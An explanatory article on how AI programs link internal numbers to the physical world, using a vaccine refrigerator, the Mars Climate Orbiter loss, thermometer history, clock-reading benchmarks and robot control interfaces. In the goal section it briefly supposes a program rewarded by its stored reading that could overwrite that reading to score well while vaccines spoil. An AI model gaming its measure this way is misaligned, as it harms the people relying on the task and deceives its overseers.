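# How an AI's internal states connect to the physical world: interfaces, sensors and the grounding problem

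## What is inside a program and what connects it to the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, which work on numbers, but the people who use them mostly care about things like whether a room is warm, a door is shut or a medicine still works. Engineers use sensors, circuits, software and motors to convert information about the surroundings into numbers and to turn the program's output into actions. Philosophers ask what makes a number inside a machine be about a temperature or a door, when the same number could equally stand for something else or for nothing. They call this the grounding problem. It matters in practice because people set AI systems goals that concern the world and ask them for reports on it, and a faulty connection can spoil both.

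### The parts and their names

An agent, in the usual textbook sense, is anything that acts in an environment. In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) count dogs, lamps and corporations as agents along with robots. They divide an agent into a controller, which computes, and a body, which interacts with the world. The body contains sensors and actuators. A sensor turns a physical condition into a signal, as a camera turns the light entering its lens into a grid of brightness values. An actuator turns a signal into a physical effect, as a motor turns a voltage into the movement of a wheel. An output channel is any route by which a program's results leave it, such as a signal to a motor or a shopping program's message to a web store. Poole and Mackworth use a shopping program to distinguish a command from its result. The program can order twelve rolls of toilet paper, but the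 household may receive none because the store has run out or the message was lost.

An internal state is the set of values a program holds at a given moment, such as the number 5.0 in a thermostat's memory. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. A delivery robot's record of where it left a parcel is a representation, and it is wrong if somebody has since moved the parcel. The distinction matters because an internal state may stand for nothing, and people often disagree about whether a given one stands for anything. In such disputes, philosophers use the word "vehicle" for something that may or may not carry content (Martínez, 2025, *Mental Representation*). "Internal state" is neutral in the same way.

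A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including things the system does not observe. For example, a robot vacuum with a world model can compute that it will reach the wall in two seconds even when the room is dark. A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the program infers rather than observes directly, such as the number of people in a room when the only sensor measures carbon dioxide.

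An ontology is the set of basic things and properties that an agent uses to model the world. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, observed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a program can store the same camera scene as an array of 512 × 512 × 3 light intensities, as a list of regions, or as a list of physical objects and their parts. The choice limits what the program can do with the information it gets. A program that could describe fluids only by the positions and velocities of molecules could not take in the ordinary facts that people have about a cup of hot coffee.

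A utility function assigns scores to outcomes, and an agent tries to achieve a high score. A chess program's utility function might assign 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. A translation layer is anything that converts between a program's internal states and things or quantities as people describe them. A sensor and its circuit are part of a translation layer, as is the line of code that displays "5.0 °C".

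### What goes into a language model and what comes out

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, works on numbers like any other program. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an identifying number, which the model uses to look up a longer list of numbers in a table. For images, a common method is to cut the picture into small patches and turn each patch's colour values into a list of the same kind. The model then multiplies and adds these lists through many layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the process as words going in, long lists of numbers in the middle, and words coming out. At the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token based on those scores,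 adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one. The result is a string of tokens, whose effect depends on the software that receives them. A chat window displays them as text, while a code interpreter runs them as code. The words "compressor on" can switch on a cooling unit's compressor only if a program connected to the unit matches them to an electrical signal.

A model operates a device through a control interface, the set of commands it can send and observations it receives. Designers can define this interface in many ways. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies through interfaces that ranged from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) output actions instead of words. The one described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026)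 takes in text, images and numerical readings of the robot's own body, and outputs robot actions as numbers. Companies have also begun to standardise the layer between models and machines. In August 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, described as a shared language for factory and laboratory equipment that AI operates.

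### A refrigerator with one sensor and one compressor

A vaccine refrigerator illustrates nearly everything above. A program has to keep it between 2 and 8 °C, using one temperature sensor and one compressor, the pump that drives the cooling. The program can only switch the compressor on or off.

The temperature range is real. The *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes the rules that American clinics follow, gives 2 to 8 °C for refrigerators and suggests setting the thermostat near the middle, at about 5 °C. Real pharmaceutical-grade units often have a microprocessor and a digital temperature sensor. A single exposure to 0 °C or colder can completely destroy a refrigerated vaccine's potency, and nothing restores it. The vial may still look normal, so a nurse cannot check the program's work by looking at the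 shelf. The thermostat dial is little help either, since according to CDC most dials show levels of coldness rather than temperatures, so someone or something has to measure the temperature.

For the program's rule, it is enough to turn McCarthy's thermostat around. McCarthy described a heating thermostat that switches the heat off one degree above the set temperature, switches it on one degree below, and in between leaves things as they are. The refrigerator program does the opposite with cold. Above 6 °C it switches the compressor on, below 4 °C it switches it off, and between 4 and 6 it repeats its last command. (With a single threshold at 5 °C the compressor would start and stop all day.)

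Suppose that a warm delivery has brought the vials to 6.2 °C. One trip around the loop then goes as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Vials to sensor | Heat flows until the sensor is about as warm as the vials around it | None, but the sensor's temperature now stands in for the vials' temperature |
| Sensor to signal | The sensor's electrical resistance changes with its temperature, and a circuit turns the resistance into a voltage | Temperature into voltage |
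| Signal to stored number | A chip measures the voltage as a whole number, and a line of code turns that into 6.2 and stores it | Voltage into number |
| Stored number to decision | 6.2 is greater than 6, so the program changes a second stored value, the command, from 0 to 1 | None: one number leads to another |
| Command to signal | An output circuit puts a voltage on a wire | Number into voltage |
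| Signal to compressor | A switch closes and the motor runs | Voltage into motion |
| Compressor to vials | The coolant draws heat from the air, the air draws heat from the vials, and the sensor cools along with them | None: the rest is physics |

Engineers call this arrangement a control loop. *Control Loop*, the official definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sensors, a controller, actuators and the communication of variables among them. It also includes outside disturbances, which produce new sensor signals and restart the process. Here, somebody opening the door would be a disturbance. *Components of a Control Loop*, a Control Guru teaching page for engineers, breaks down a home heating system in a similar way and lists the house temperature separately from the signal that the sensor transmits. In everyday speech people call both "the temperature",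 and most of the trouble with translation begins when they forget that the two are different.

The middle of the loop, where the program computes, has a compact mathematical form. Poole and Mackworth write it as two functions:

s(t+1) = remember(s(t), p(t))

c(t) = command(s(t), p(t))

Here p(t) is the percept, which is what the sensors deliver at time t; s(t) is whatever the program has kept from earlier; and c(t) is the command it issues. In the refrigerator, p(t) is 6.2, s(t) is the last command, 0, and c(t) is 1. The vials appear in neither function. The program computes everything from the reading and its own memory, so the vials can affect what it computes only by affecting the next reading.

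A slightly better program would keep an estimate of the vials' temperature as well. Air warms quickly when the door opens and vials warm slowly, so a sensor hanging in the air gives a poor picture of the vials for a few minutes. The program can allow for this by moving its estimate, e, only a tenth of the way towards each new reading:

e(t+1) = e(t) + 0.1 × (p(t) − e(t))

If the estimate is 5 and the air reading jumps to 9, the new estimate is 5.4. That estimate is a latent variable, since no sensor measures it. Clinics get similar smoothing from hardware. CDC's *Temperature Monitoring Equipment* recommends a buffered probe, a sensor in a small container of liquid, glass beads or sand, so that a brief draught of warm air hardly changes its reading. If the program could also compute how warm the vials would be in an hour with the compressor off, it would have a small world model. Its ontology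 would still contain only a temperature, a time and a switch, with no doors, nurses or vaccines.

Martínez distinguishes content that informs from content that gets something done. The stored 6.2 is a reading, which informs, and the stored 1 is a command, which is meant to get something done. Unlike a reading, a command cannot be false, but it can fail, and the program may have no internal state that registers the failure. McCarthy once had an overheated upper floor at home and wondered which of two thermostats had the temperature wrong. Both were right. The controller had sent the correct signal, but a valve had stuck, and nothing in the system recorded that the water was still flowing. Likewise, a stored 1 in the refrigerator means that the program has sent the signal for "on", whether or not the compressor is running.

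### Three questions about the loop

Someone who worries about the connection between this program and its vials could have any of three concerns, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

One worry is accuracy, since the program may hold 5.0 when the vials are at 1.5. CDC warns that a device near a wall, a vent or the door may read warmer or colder than the vaccine. Sensors also drift with age, which is why clinics calibrate them. The program has no independent way to check the vials. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* notes that in many cases, all an agent has to go on is that some sensor appears to be producing some value. But a person with a second, trustworthy thermometer can find the error and its size, so this is basically a question of measurement.

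Another question is whether the stored number is about the vials' temperature, or about anything at all. Measuring the temperature can't settle this. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that one could attach a thermostat's control mechanism to different devices and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The refrigerator program would work equally well with a depth gauge and a drain pump. It would hold the same 6.2 in the same place in memory and switch its output to 1 by the same rule, but the 6.2 would now be about water. The word "temperature" in the source code makes no difference to what the machine does. McCarthy similarly remarked that the inner structure of the phrase "too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. If the number is about the vials, something besides the number must make it so. Theories of reference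 differ over whether that is the wiring, the purpose of the design, the history of the device, or the people who read the display.

This worry and the one about accuracy can each arise without the other. The rings in a tree stump track the tree's age quite well, but, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. If somebody misleads a scrub jay about where its food is hidden, the jay's memory is still about the food, even though it is wrong.

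The last worry concerns the program's goal. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, use the term "performance measure" for the criteria that determine how successful an agent is. A clinic's criterion is that the vials stay between 2 and 8 °C. Suppose the program has a utility function, which could take one of two forms. The first gives a point for every minute in which the vials are between 2 and 8 °C. The second gives a point for every minute in which the stored number is between 2 and 8. While the sensor is accurate and in the right place, both give the same score, so nobody watching the refrigerator could tell which one the program has. Then a cleaner mistakenly puts the sensor back in a second refrigerator, which has its own thermostat and stays at 5 °C. The reading settles at 5, the program keeps repeating its last command, and the vials freeze or warm up, depending on what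 that command was. The program is now failing according to the first utility function but has a perfect score according to the second.

A program that can act only through the wire to the compressor has little opportunity to cause such a situation by itself. If it could also overwrite its stored readings, the second version would reward the program for writing 5.0 there and letting the vials warm.

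## How a number comes to stand for a physical quantity

The refrigerator's sensor delivers a voltage, while the program's rule is about degrees. A formula with two constants, which an engineer wrote, connects them. Suppose that the sensor and its circuit give 500 millivolts (mV) at 0 °C and 10 mV more for every degree above that. A converter chip measures the voltage and passes on a whole number, the count, at one count per millivolt. If N is the count and T the temperature in degrees Celsius, then

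N = 500 + 10T, and so T = (N − 500)/10

A count of 550 therefore means 5 °C. The vaccine range of 2 to 8 °C corresponds to 520 to 580 counts, and the program's switching points, 4 and 6 °C, correspond to 540 and 560.

The program could do its job without the formula. "Compressor on above 560, off below 540" produces the same behaviour as the rule in degrees. The engineer needs the formula to choose 560 and 540, but the program needs it only if a person will read the display or other software requires input in degrees.

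### Three ways to hold the wrong temperature

Suppose a programmer adds a line that converts the reading to Fahrenheit for an American clinic's display, and by mistake sends the converted value to the control rule too. At 5 °C that value is 41, which is greater than 6, so the compressor starts. It will stop only when the value falls below 4, and 4 °F is about −15.6 °C, so the vials will freeze long before then. A wrong constant can do less damage. If somebody types 510 instead of 500, every reading is one degree too low, and the program keeps the vials between 5 and 7 °C instead of between 4 and 6. That is still a safe temperature, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

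The sensor can also drift. Suppose the code is right, but the sensor has aged and its output is now 40 mV too high. With the vials at 1 °C, the voltage is 550 mV instead of 510, and the program computes 5 °C. When the program keeps the reading between 4 and 6 °C, the vials are actually between 0 and 2 °C, and at the bottom of each cycle they are cold enough to be ruined.

Finally, somebody might push the sensor against the cooling plate. A few minutes after the compressor starts, the plate is at 3 °C, the count is 530, and the program computes 3.0, which is correct for the plate. The formula and the sensor both work, but the program switches the compressor off while the vials at the other end of the shelf are still at 9 °C, and they stay warm.

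A technician can find the first two faults with a cup of ice and water, which stays at 0 °C. In the cup, the drifted sensor reads 4.0 and the Fahrenheit program gives 32. The sensor from the cooling plate reads 0.0 and passes the test.

The program can't check its sensor in a cup of ice. It has only its past counts and commands, which reveal some faults better than others. A check that rejects any value above 35 would catch the Fahrenheit mistake, but no check of this kind would catch the 510. The misplaced sensor's reading drops several degrees soon after the compressor starts and climbs again soon after it stops, and vials full of liquid can't change temperature that fast. A program with a small world model of how vials warm and cool could infer that its sensor was measuring something else.

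Slow drift is much harder to detect, since the program's own control keeps the reading between 4 and 6 whatever the sensor has done. One might hope to see it in the compressor's running time, because a colder box takes in more heat from the room. But suppose that the inside warms in proportion to the difference between the room temperature, R, and the inside temperature, T, and that the compressor removes heat at a steady rate:

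rate of change of T = k(R − T) − cu

Here k describes how leaky the box is, c is the cooling power, and u is 1 when the compressor is on and 0 when it is off. The drifted reading is r = T + 4. Putting r − 4 in place of T gives

rate of change of r = k((R + 4) − r) − cu

The same equation describes an accurate sensor in a room four degrees warmer. In a room at 21 °C, vials at 1 °C take in heat a quarter faster than vials at 5 °C would, so the compressor runs longer. It would run just as long with an accurate sensor, vials at 5 °C and a room at 25 °C. Without a thermometer in the room, the program can't distinguish a faulty sensor from a warmer room, however many readings it collects.

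### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a program used the wrong unit. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept adding momentum to the wheels, so the spacecraft periodically fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know the impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A program on the ground calculated the impulse and wrote it to a file for the navigation software to read. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the program recorded a push of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software read it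 as 1 newton-second.

The value 1 was correct in the units of the program that wrote it. The mistake arose in passing it from one program to another, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the chain end to end.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its first closest approach. During the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it fell to as little as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as 80 km, but a later reconstruction with corrected units put the actual altitude at 57 km. The signal disappeared on 23 September, and the unit error was discovered on 29 September.

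The navigators first used the files in April and noticed within a week that something was wrong with the thruster figures. They could not easily measure the error from Earth, because Doppler tracking gives a spacecraft's speed along the line of sight and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. As with the refrigerator's drifted sensor, the available data hardly changed with the quantity that mattered. The spacecraft also did its own version of the calculation, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigation team learned of these data only long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing these data with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem, and for the next lander they recommended checking the main navigation method against others.

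### How anyone checked the first thermometer

The technician's test depends on ice water being at 0 °C, and a sensor's data sheet depends on somebody having compared its voltage with a better thermometer, which also needed checking. Philosophers call this the coordination problem: how can anyone establish that an instrument's readings match a quantity when instruments provide the only access to it?

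We can't observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do that, we need a law connecting height to temperature, but to test the law, we would have to compare heights with temperatures we don't yet have. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) states this problem most explicitly. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach raised it in *Principles of the Theory of Heat* (1896), arguing that nature does not dictate which substance's expansion should define equal steps of temperature, so people have to choose. Bas van Fraassen, in *Scientific Representation* (2008), divided the problem into two questions, what temperature is and what counts as measuring it, and argued that nobody can answer either one independently of the other.

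Thermometer makers faced this difficulty in practice. Chang reproduces figures from an 1836 textbook for thermometers filled with different liquids, all marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read about 44 and the water one about 26. Any maker could say that their own liquid expanded evenly and the others did not. Testing the thermometers again in ice or boiling water would not settle the question, since all three agreed at those two points.

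Chang argues that people got out of the circle gradually, by correcting one imperfect standard with the next. They started with touch, which is good enough to tell hot from cold, and accepted instruments whose readings rose when things felt hotter. The instruments proved more consistent than hands (the same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in hot water), so people trusted the instruments over their hands when the two disagreed. They then used the instruments to look for events that always happened at the same temperature, and marked scales by them. With those scales they found that the temperature of boiling water varied more than they had assumed and that steam was steadier, so they adjusted the scale. Chang calls this process, in which each stage relies on the one before and may correct it, epistemic iteration.

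In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without needing to know the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well, so Regnault preferred air. This test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't prove one right, because instruments that agree may share an error. Chang accepts this, and judges the process by whether measurements become more consistent and precise, without claiming that it ends in certainty.

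Regnault could compare two thermometers in one bath or build a third. The refrigerator program cannot inspect its sensor and has no other to compare it with, so it cannot use Chang's method as it stands. It can only turn its one switch on and off, and by the equation for r, no sequence of switching will distinguish a four-degree drift in its sensor from a warmer room.

A second sensor would reveal an error once the two readings diverged, but not which sensor was wrong. With three sensors, the program could use the reading that most of them agreed on, but this would fail if they all came from the same production batch and aged in the same way. It would be better to check the sensor against a fixed point, such as the freezing point of water. An engineer could seal a little water around the sensor and, with the shelves empty, have the program cool it until it froze. The temperature of freezing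 water stays near 0 °C for a while, so the reading would level off. If it levelled off at 4.0, the program could subtract four degrees from then on. The clinic's complaints could also serve as a check, as touch once did. If staff reported which batches had spoiled, the program could move its switching points until the spoiling stopped, without using degrees, though this would be expensive because more stock could spoil in the meantime.

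The program would still rely on people to tell it that the water is there and that it freezes at 0 °C. But the early thermometer makers also relied on a starting point they had not justified, which was how warm things felt to their hands. The difference seems to be how many independent comparisons each can make, and by that measure a robot that could carry several thermometers between ice and steam would be much closer to Regnault than to the refrigerator.

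### Readings without a written formula

A clinic could also point a camera at a dial thermometer on the shelf and have a multimodal model, a language model that accepts images, read the dial. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until pictures of dials tend to produce the right answers. The conversion is somewhere among those numbers, rather than in constants such as 500 and 10 that someone wrote down.

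Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on clocks, where the correct rule is simple. Measured clockwise from 12, the minute hand's angle is 6° for each minute, and the hour hand's angle is 30° for each hour plus half a degree for each minute. At 10:10, the minute hand is at 60° and the hour hand is at 305°. Because the hour hand also gives a rough indication of the minutes, some mistakes are detectable from the picture alone. If a reader swaps the hands at 10:10, the supposed hour hand is at exactly two o'clock while the supposed minute hand shows almost 51 minutes past, a combination that is impossible on a working clock.

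Models still make large mistakes when reading analog clocks. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives results on ClockBench, a test by Alek Safar with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. People read valid clocks correctly 90.1% of the time, while the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 High, scored 50.6%. Among wrong answers, the median error was three minutes for people and between one and three hours for models. Misjudging the minute hand by a few degrees changes the reading by only about a minute, so the models' larger errors probably come from confusing the hands or picking the wrong hour. Their arithmetic seems to be fine, since according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that had read a time correctly almost always got the follow-up calculations right, such as converting it to another time zone.

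*AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly when ClockBench launched in September 2025. A year later, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, read 66.7% correctly.

Training a model on more clock images may not be enough to make it read clocks reliably. In a 2025 experiment by Fu and colleagues, described by Stanford HAI, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images got better at reading familiar styles but not real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) treats such failures as a problem of representation and examines whether a network's features are organised by a dial's physical state or by its appearance. If they are organised by physical state, a plain kitchen clock and a clock with Roman numerals would produce similar activations when both show 4:20.

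These errors are also harder to correct than drift. The drifted sensor is always off by four degrees, so testing it once in a cup of ice reveals the error, and a single subtraction corrects it. A learned reader, however, may read the test dial correctly and still be hours off on the next one.

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time. Ordinary generators get both hands within 6° of the right place less than 1% of the time and tend to draw 10:10 whatever the request. The new generator's success depended a lot on how the researchers encoded the angle. As judged by GPT-5.6, it succeeded in 0.2% of cases when given the plain number and 71.8% when given the angle's sine and cosine. The directions 1° and 359° are almost the same, and their sines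 and cosines are close together, but the numbers 1 and 359 are far apart.

To score the pictures, Güzelant and colleagues needed to know what time each one showed, and there was no record of that, since nobody had set the hands. They compared several readers:

| Reader | Both hands within 6°, quarter-hour times | Both hands within 6°, other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
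| ItsAboutTime, a network built to read clocks | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| People (100 of the quarter-hour pictures) | 75.3% | not tested |

The generator scores much worse at times like 3:37 than at 3:45 when the two language models read its clocks, but equally well at both when ItsAboutTime reads them. ItsAboutTime is more likely to be right, because a reader working from the picture alone would hardly ever misread a clock as showing the requested time. The generator's high score with ItsAboutTime is therefore good evidence that the hands are in the right places and that the language models are misreading them. Comparing the instruments revealed something about them without the true values, as it did with Regnault's thermometers.

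Industrial gauges require even more of a reader than clocks do. The reader has to work out the interval between tick marks, the decimal place and the unit (*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, 2025). Google DeepMind has trained models for this work, partly so that Boston Dynamics' robot Spot can inspect factories. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that, in the company's own test, the previous model read 23% of instruments correctly and the new one 86%. The figure rose to 93% when the new model could zoom in, mark points on the image and run code to estimate proportions and intervals, so it did best when part of the conversion was again explicit arithmetic. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the next version could also read rulers and liquid thermometers by July.

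Models had more trouble with moving needles. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on videos of circular, linear and Vernier gauges. The models had only a limited ability to follow the needle and interpret the scale, and the researchers concluded that they lacked the reliability and traceability that safety-critical monitoring needs. Traceability means that an unbroken chain of comparisons connects a reading to an agreed standard. An engineer can document such a chain for the constants 500 and 10 in the refrigerator's sensor. A network has no equivalent constants to check, so its developers have to rely on testing it on many dials.

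Even a high score on such tests may not be enough for a control loop. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. A refrigerator that read its dial once a minute with 97% accuracy would get about 43 wrong readings a day. Taking the median of several readings would remove most isolated errors, but it would not help if the model misread the dial whenever the needle passed behind the same patch of glare.

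## How the control interface limits what a model can do in the world

The refrigerator program only has to produce a 0 or a 1, because its compressor is either on or off. A robot arm may have seven joints, each with a motor, but a language model produces only tokens. A translation layer has to turn those tokens into movement, and engineers can put it almost anywhere between the model and the motors. Its placement determines how much of the work the model has to do. In experiments in 2026, placement often affected the results as much as the choice of model did.

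### From motor torques to whole skills

LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated kitchen scenes, includes the instruction "put the plate on the stove". At the lowest level of control, the model sets the torque, or turning force, of each motor, so it must itself allow for gravity, the weight of the arm and the slipperiness of the plate. One level up, the model sets the angle of each joint, and a motor controller calculates the torques.

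Higher still, the model says where the hand should go, and software computes the joint angles. Roboticists call this calculation inverse kinematics. For an arm with two joints that moves in a flat plane, the hand is at

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

where a and b are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm, θ₁ is the shoulder angle and θ₂ the elbow angle. Inverse kinematics starts from x and y and finds the angles. Suppose that both parts of the arm are 40 cm long and the plate is 40 cm across and 40 cm up. Angles of 0° and 90° put the hand there, with the elbow low, but so do 90° and −90°, with the elbow high. A model that sends only the hand's position doesn't choose between them, so it may not foresee that the elbow will knock over a pan. In return, it avoids a calculation in which small errors are costly. With the shoulder wrong by 5°, the hand misses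 the plate by about 5 cm.

A model can also write a controller that then runs without the model's help, or train one by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many movements in a simulator and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers call the trained network a policy, and they can also supply one ready-made. For example, a pretrained walking policy turns the command "forward at half a metre per second" into footsteps.

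A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy for handling objects rather than for walking, and it usually learns from recorded demonstrations. In the LIBERO benchmark, it outputs each movement as seven numbers that specify how the hand shifts and rotates and what the gripper does. A language model that supervises a VLA receives these numbers as a proposal and can pass them on, edit them or replace them.

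| Level | What the model produces | What other software works out | What the model no longer sees or chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A force for every joint | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Hand movements | A shift and rotation of the hand, gripper open or closed | Joint angles and torques | The position of the elbow, the load on each motor |
| Controller code | A program | Each command, as the program runs | Events during the run |
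| Pretrained walking policy | A speed and a direction | Footsteps and balance | What each leg is doing |
| Supervision of a VLA | Approval or correction of a proposed movement | The proposal | The reason for the proposal |
| Skill library | The name of a skill and its target | The grasp, the path and the balance | Everything between the call and the reported outcome |

### The same models through different interfaces

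In July 2026 Berman and colleagues published an experiment that tested the same dozen models at most of these levels. The models controlled some simple simulated devices, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a robot arm with seven. Every model received the same prompt for a given interface, and most combinations had at least 35 trials. The tasks partly changed with the interface, because a model that can't keep a robot standing using motor torques can't walk it through a maze. The arm therefore gives the cleanest comparison, since it attempted the same 40 LIBERO tasks, five times each, under two kinds of control.

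In one setup, the model moved the hand itself and received images and readings from force sensors in the gripper after every movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completing 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models often reached or touched the right object before something went wrong.

In the other setup, the models supervised a VLA called MolmoAct. They all completed far more tasks than in the first setup, but did worse than MolmoAct alone because they changed proposals that would have worked. Mythos Preview lost more this way than two older Claude models because it overrode the VLA more often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, several models had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

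Legged robots showed a similar pattern. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor, whether it set the motor commands or wrote a controller. With a pretrained walking policy, models could steer the quadruped to a marked table or through simple courses, but they lost track of its position on longer ones.

Speed alone would have ruled out direct control of a legged robot in real time. Keeping one upright takes a command about every 12 milliseconds, while the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds without extended reasoning. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation of the legged robots while the model computed, so those results show what a much faster model could do rather than what anyone could deploy. They did not pause it for the arm, which holds its position between commands.

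A model can avoid the delay by writing a controller, which runs at full speed once it is finished. Three Claude models wrote programs that balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds. But a program can respond only to situations its code covers. When the trials included starts with the robot on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 could not get it to stand at all.

### A cursor, a compass and a trash can

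Some of the largest gains came from small additions to what the models received. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor, a red X that the model could move over the picture from the gripper's camera, and the interface reported which object was under the X and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview's successes rose from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts (6% to 32%), and the other models also improved a lot. For the quadruped, adding a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees improved the result of every configuration they tried.

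Depth maps, which colour a picture by distance, made little difference, and on the quadruped they slightly hurt the stronger models. A depth map contains the distance of everything in view, but to use it, a model has to find the object, judge its colour and convert that into a distance. The cursor gives only one distance at a time, but as a number labelled with the object's name.

Later results also suggest that the form of the information was the problem. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra retrieve depth measurements when it needed them. Without them, it completed eight of ten simulated tasks instead of nine and needed a quarter more decisions. The one-task difference could be due to chance. But on a real robot, the model repeatedly missed its grasp when folding a towel and succeeded once it had depth readings.

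An accurate visual aid can also mislead a model. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real quadruped robot around an office, with a green crosshair drawn at the centre of the camera image. In a hallway, the crosshair helped the model notice that the robot was pointing too far to the right. Then, when a small trash can appeared ahead, the model identified it, stated that it was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The can caught on a leg, and the robot dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

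A crosshair shows a direction but not the robot's width. If a robot is 30 cm wide, a can 10 cm to the left of its centre line is left of the crosshair but still in the robot's path. The refrigerator sensor that somebody pushed against the cooling plate failed in a similar way, by correctly measuring something other than what mattered. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table, saw the table's reflection in a glass door, and sent the robot towards the door until somebody stopped it.

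### What had changed by November

Many researchers had long thought that language models could plan a robot's tasks but not control it. In September 2026 the computer scientist Phillip Isola listed their reasons: the models were too slow, had poor spatial abilities and understood too little about physical cause and effect. He argued in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that newer models were starting to overcome these limits. Results from the next three months mostly support his claim about spatial abilities and physical understanding, but support it much less for speed.

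Models can now often complete manipulation tasks by moving the hand themselves, so the July finding that they rarely do is out of date. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (SenseTime, 2026) reports success rates above 95% for GPT-6 Astra on several harder variants of LIBERO. Before the test, the model studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself notes and helper programs, and during the test it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one variant, though, its success rate exceeded 97% within the normal limit. Without demonstrations, it completed 83.3% of attempts on a benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks in *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Huang and colleagues tested four models on picking up the right object from a description, and three scored above 95%, with partial credit for unfinished attempts.

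On a harder set of handling tasks, including pouring, scooping and sorting, the best of those four models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 46.7%, while leading policies trained for robots scored 63 to 66%. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because the gripper kept failing to grasp the rim. In tests on real robots without demonstrations, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 17 successes in 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, but none in 11 attempts at inserting a plug.

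July's other discouraging result was that supervising a VLA, MolmoAct, made it perform worse on LIBERO. The SenseTime team found that supervision can also do better than either model alone. On a benchmark of difficult tasks, a VLA called π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time by itself and GPT-6 Astra 15.6%. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out without review, the success rate was 5.8%. It rose to 23.6% when Astra reviewed each proposed movement, and to 25.8% when it reviewed four at a time, which used about a third as many tokens. But π0.5 was weak on these tasks, while MolmoAct was strong on LIBERO, so supervision had less room to make π0.5 worse.

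Models also still struggle to judge when to trust a VLA. Wu and colleagues let Astra choose at each step whether to act itself or hand over to a VLA. It handed over most of the time, even when the VLA was unreliable, and the success rate fell from 90% to 58.3%. In July, Mythos Preview had made the opposite mistake of relying on a VLA too little.

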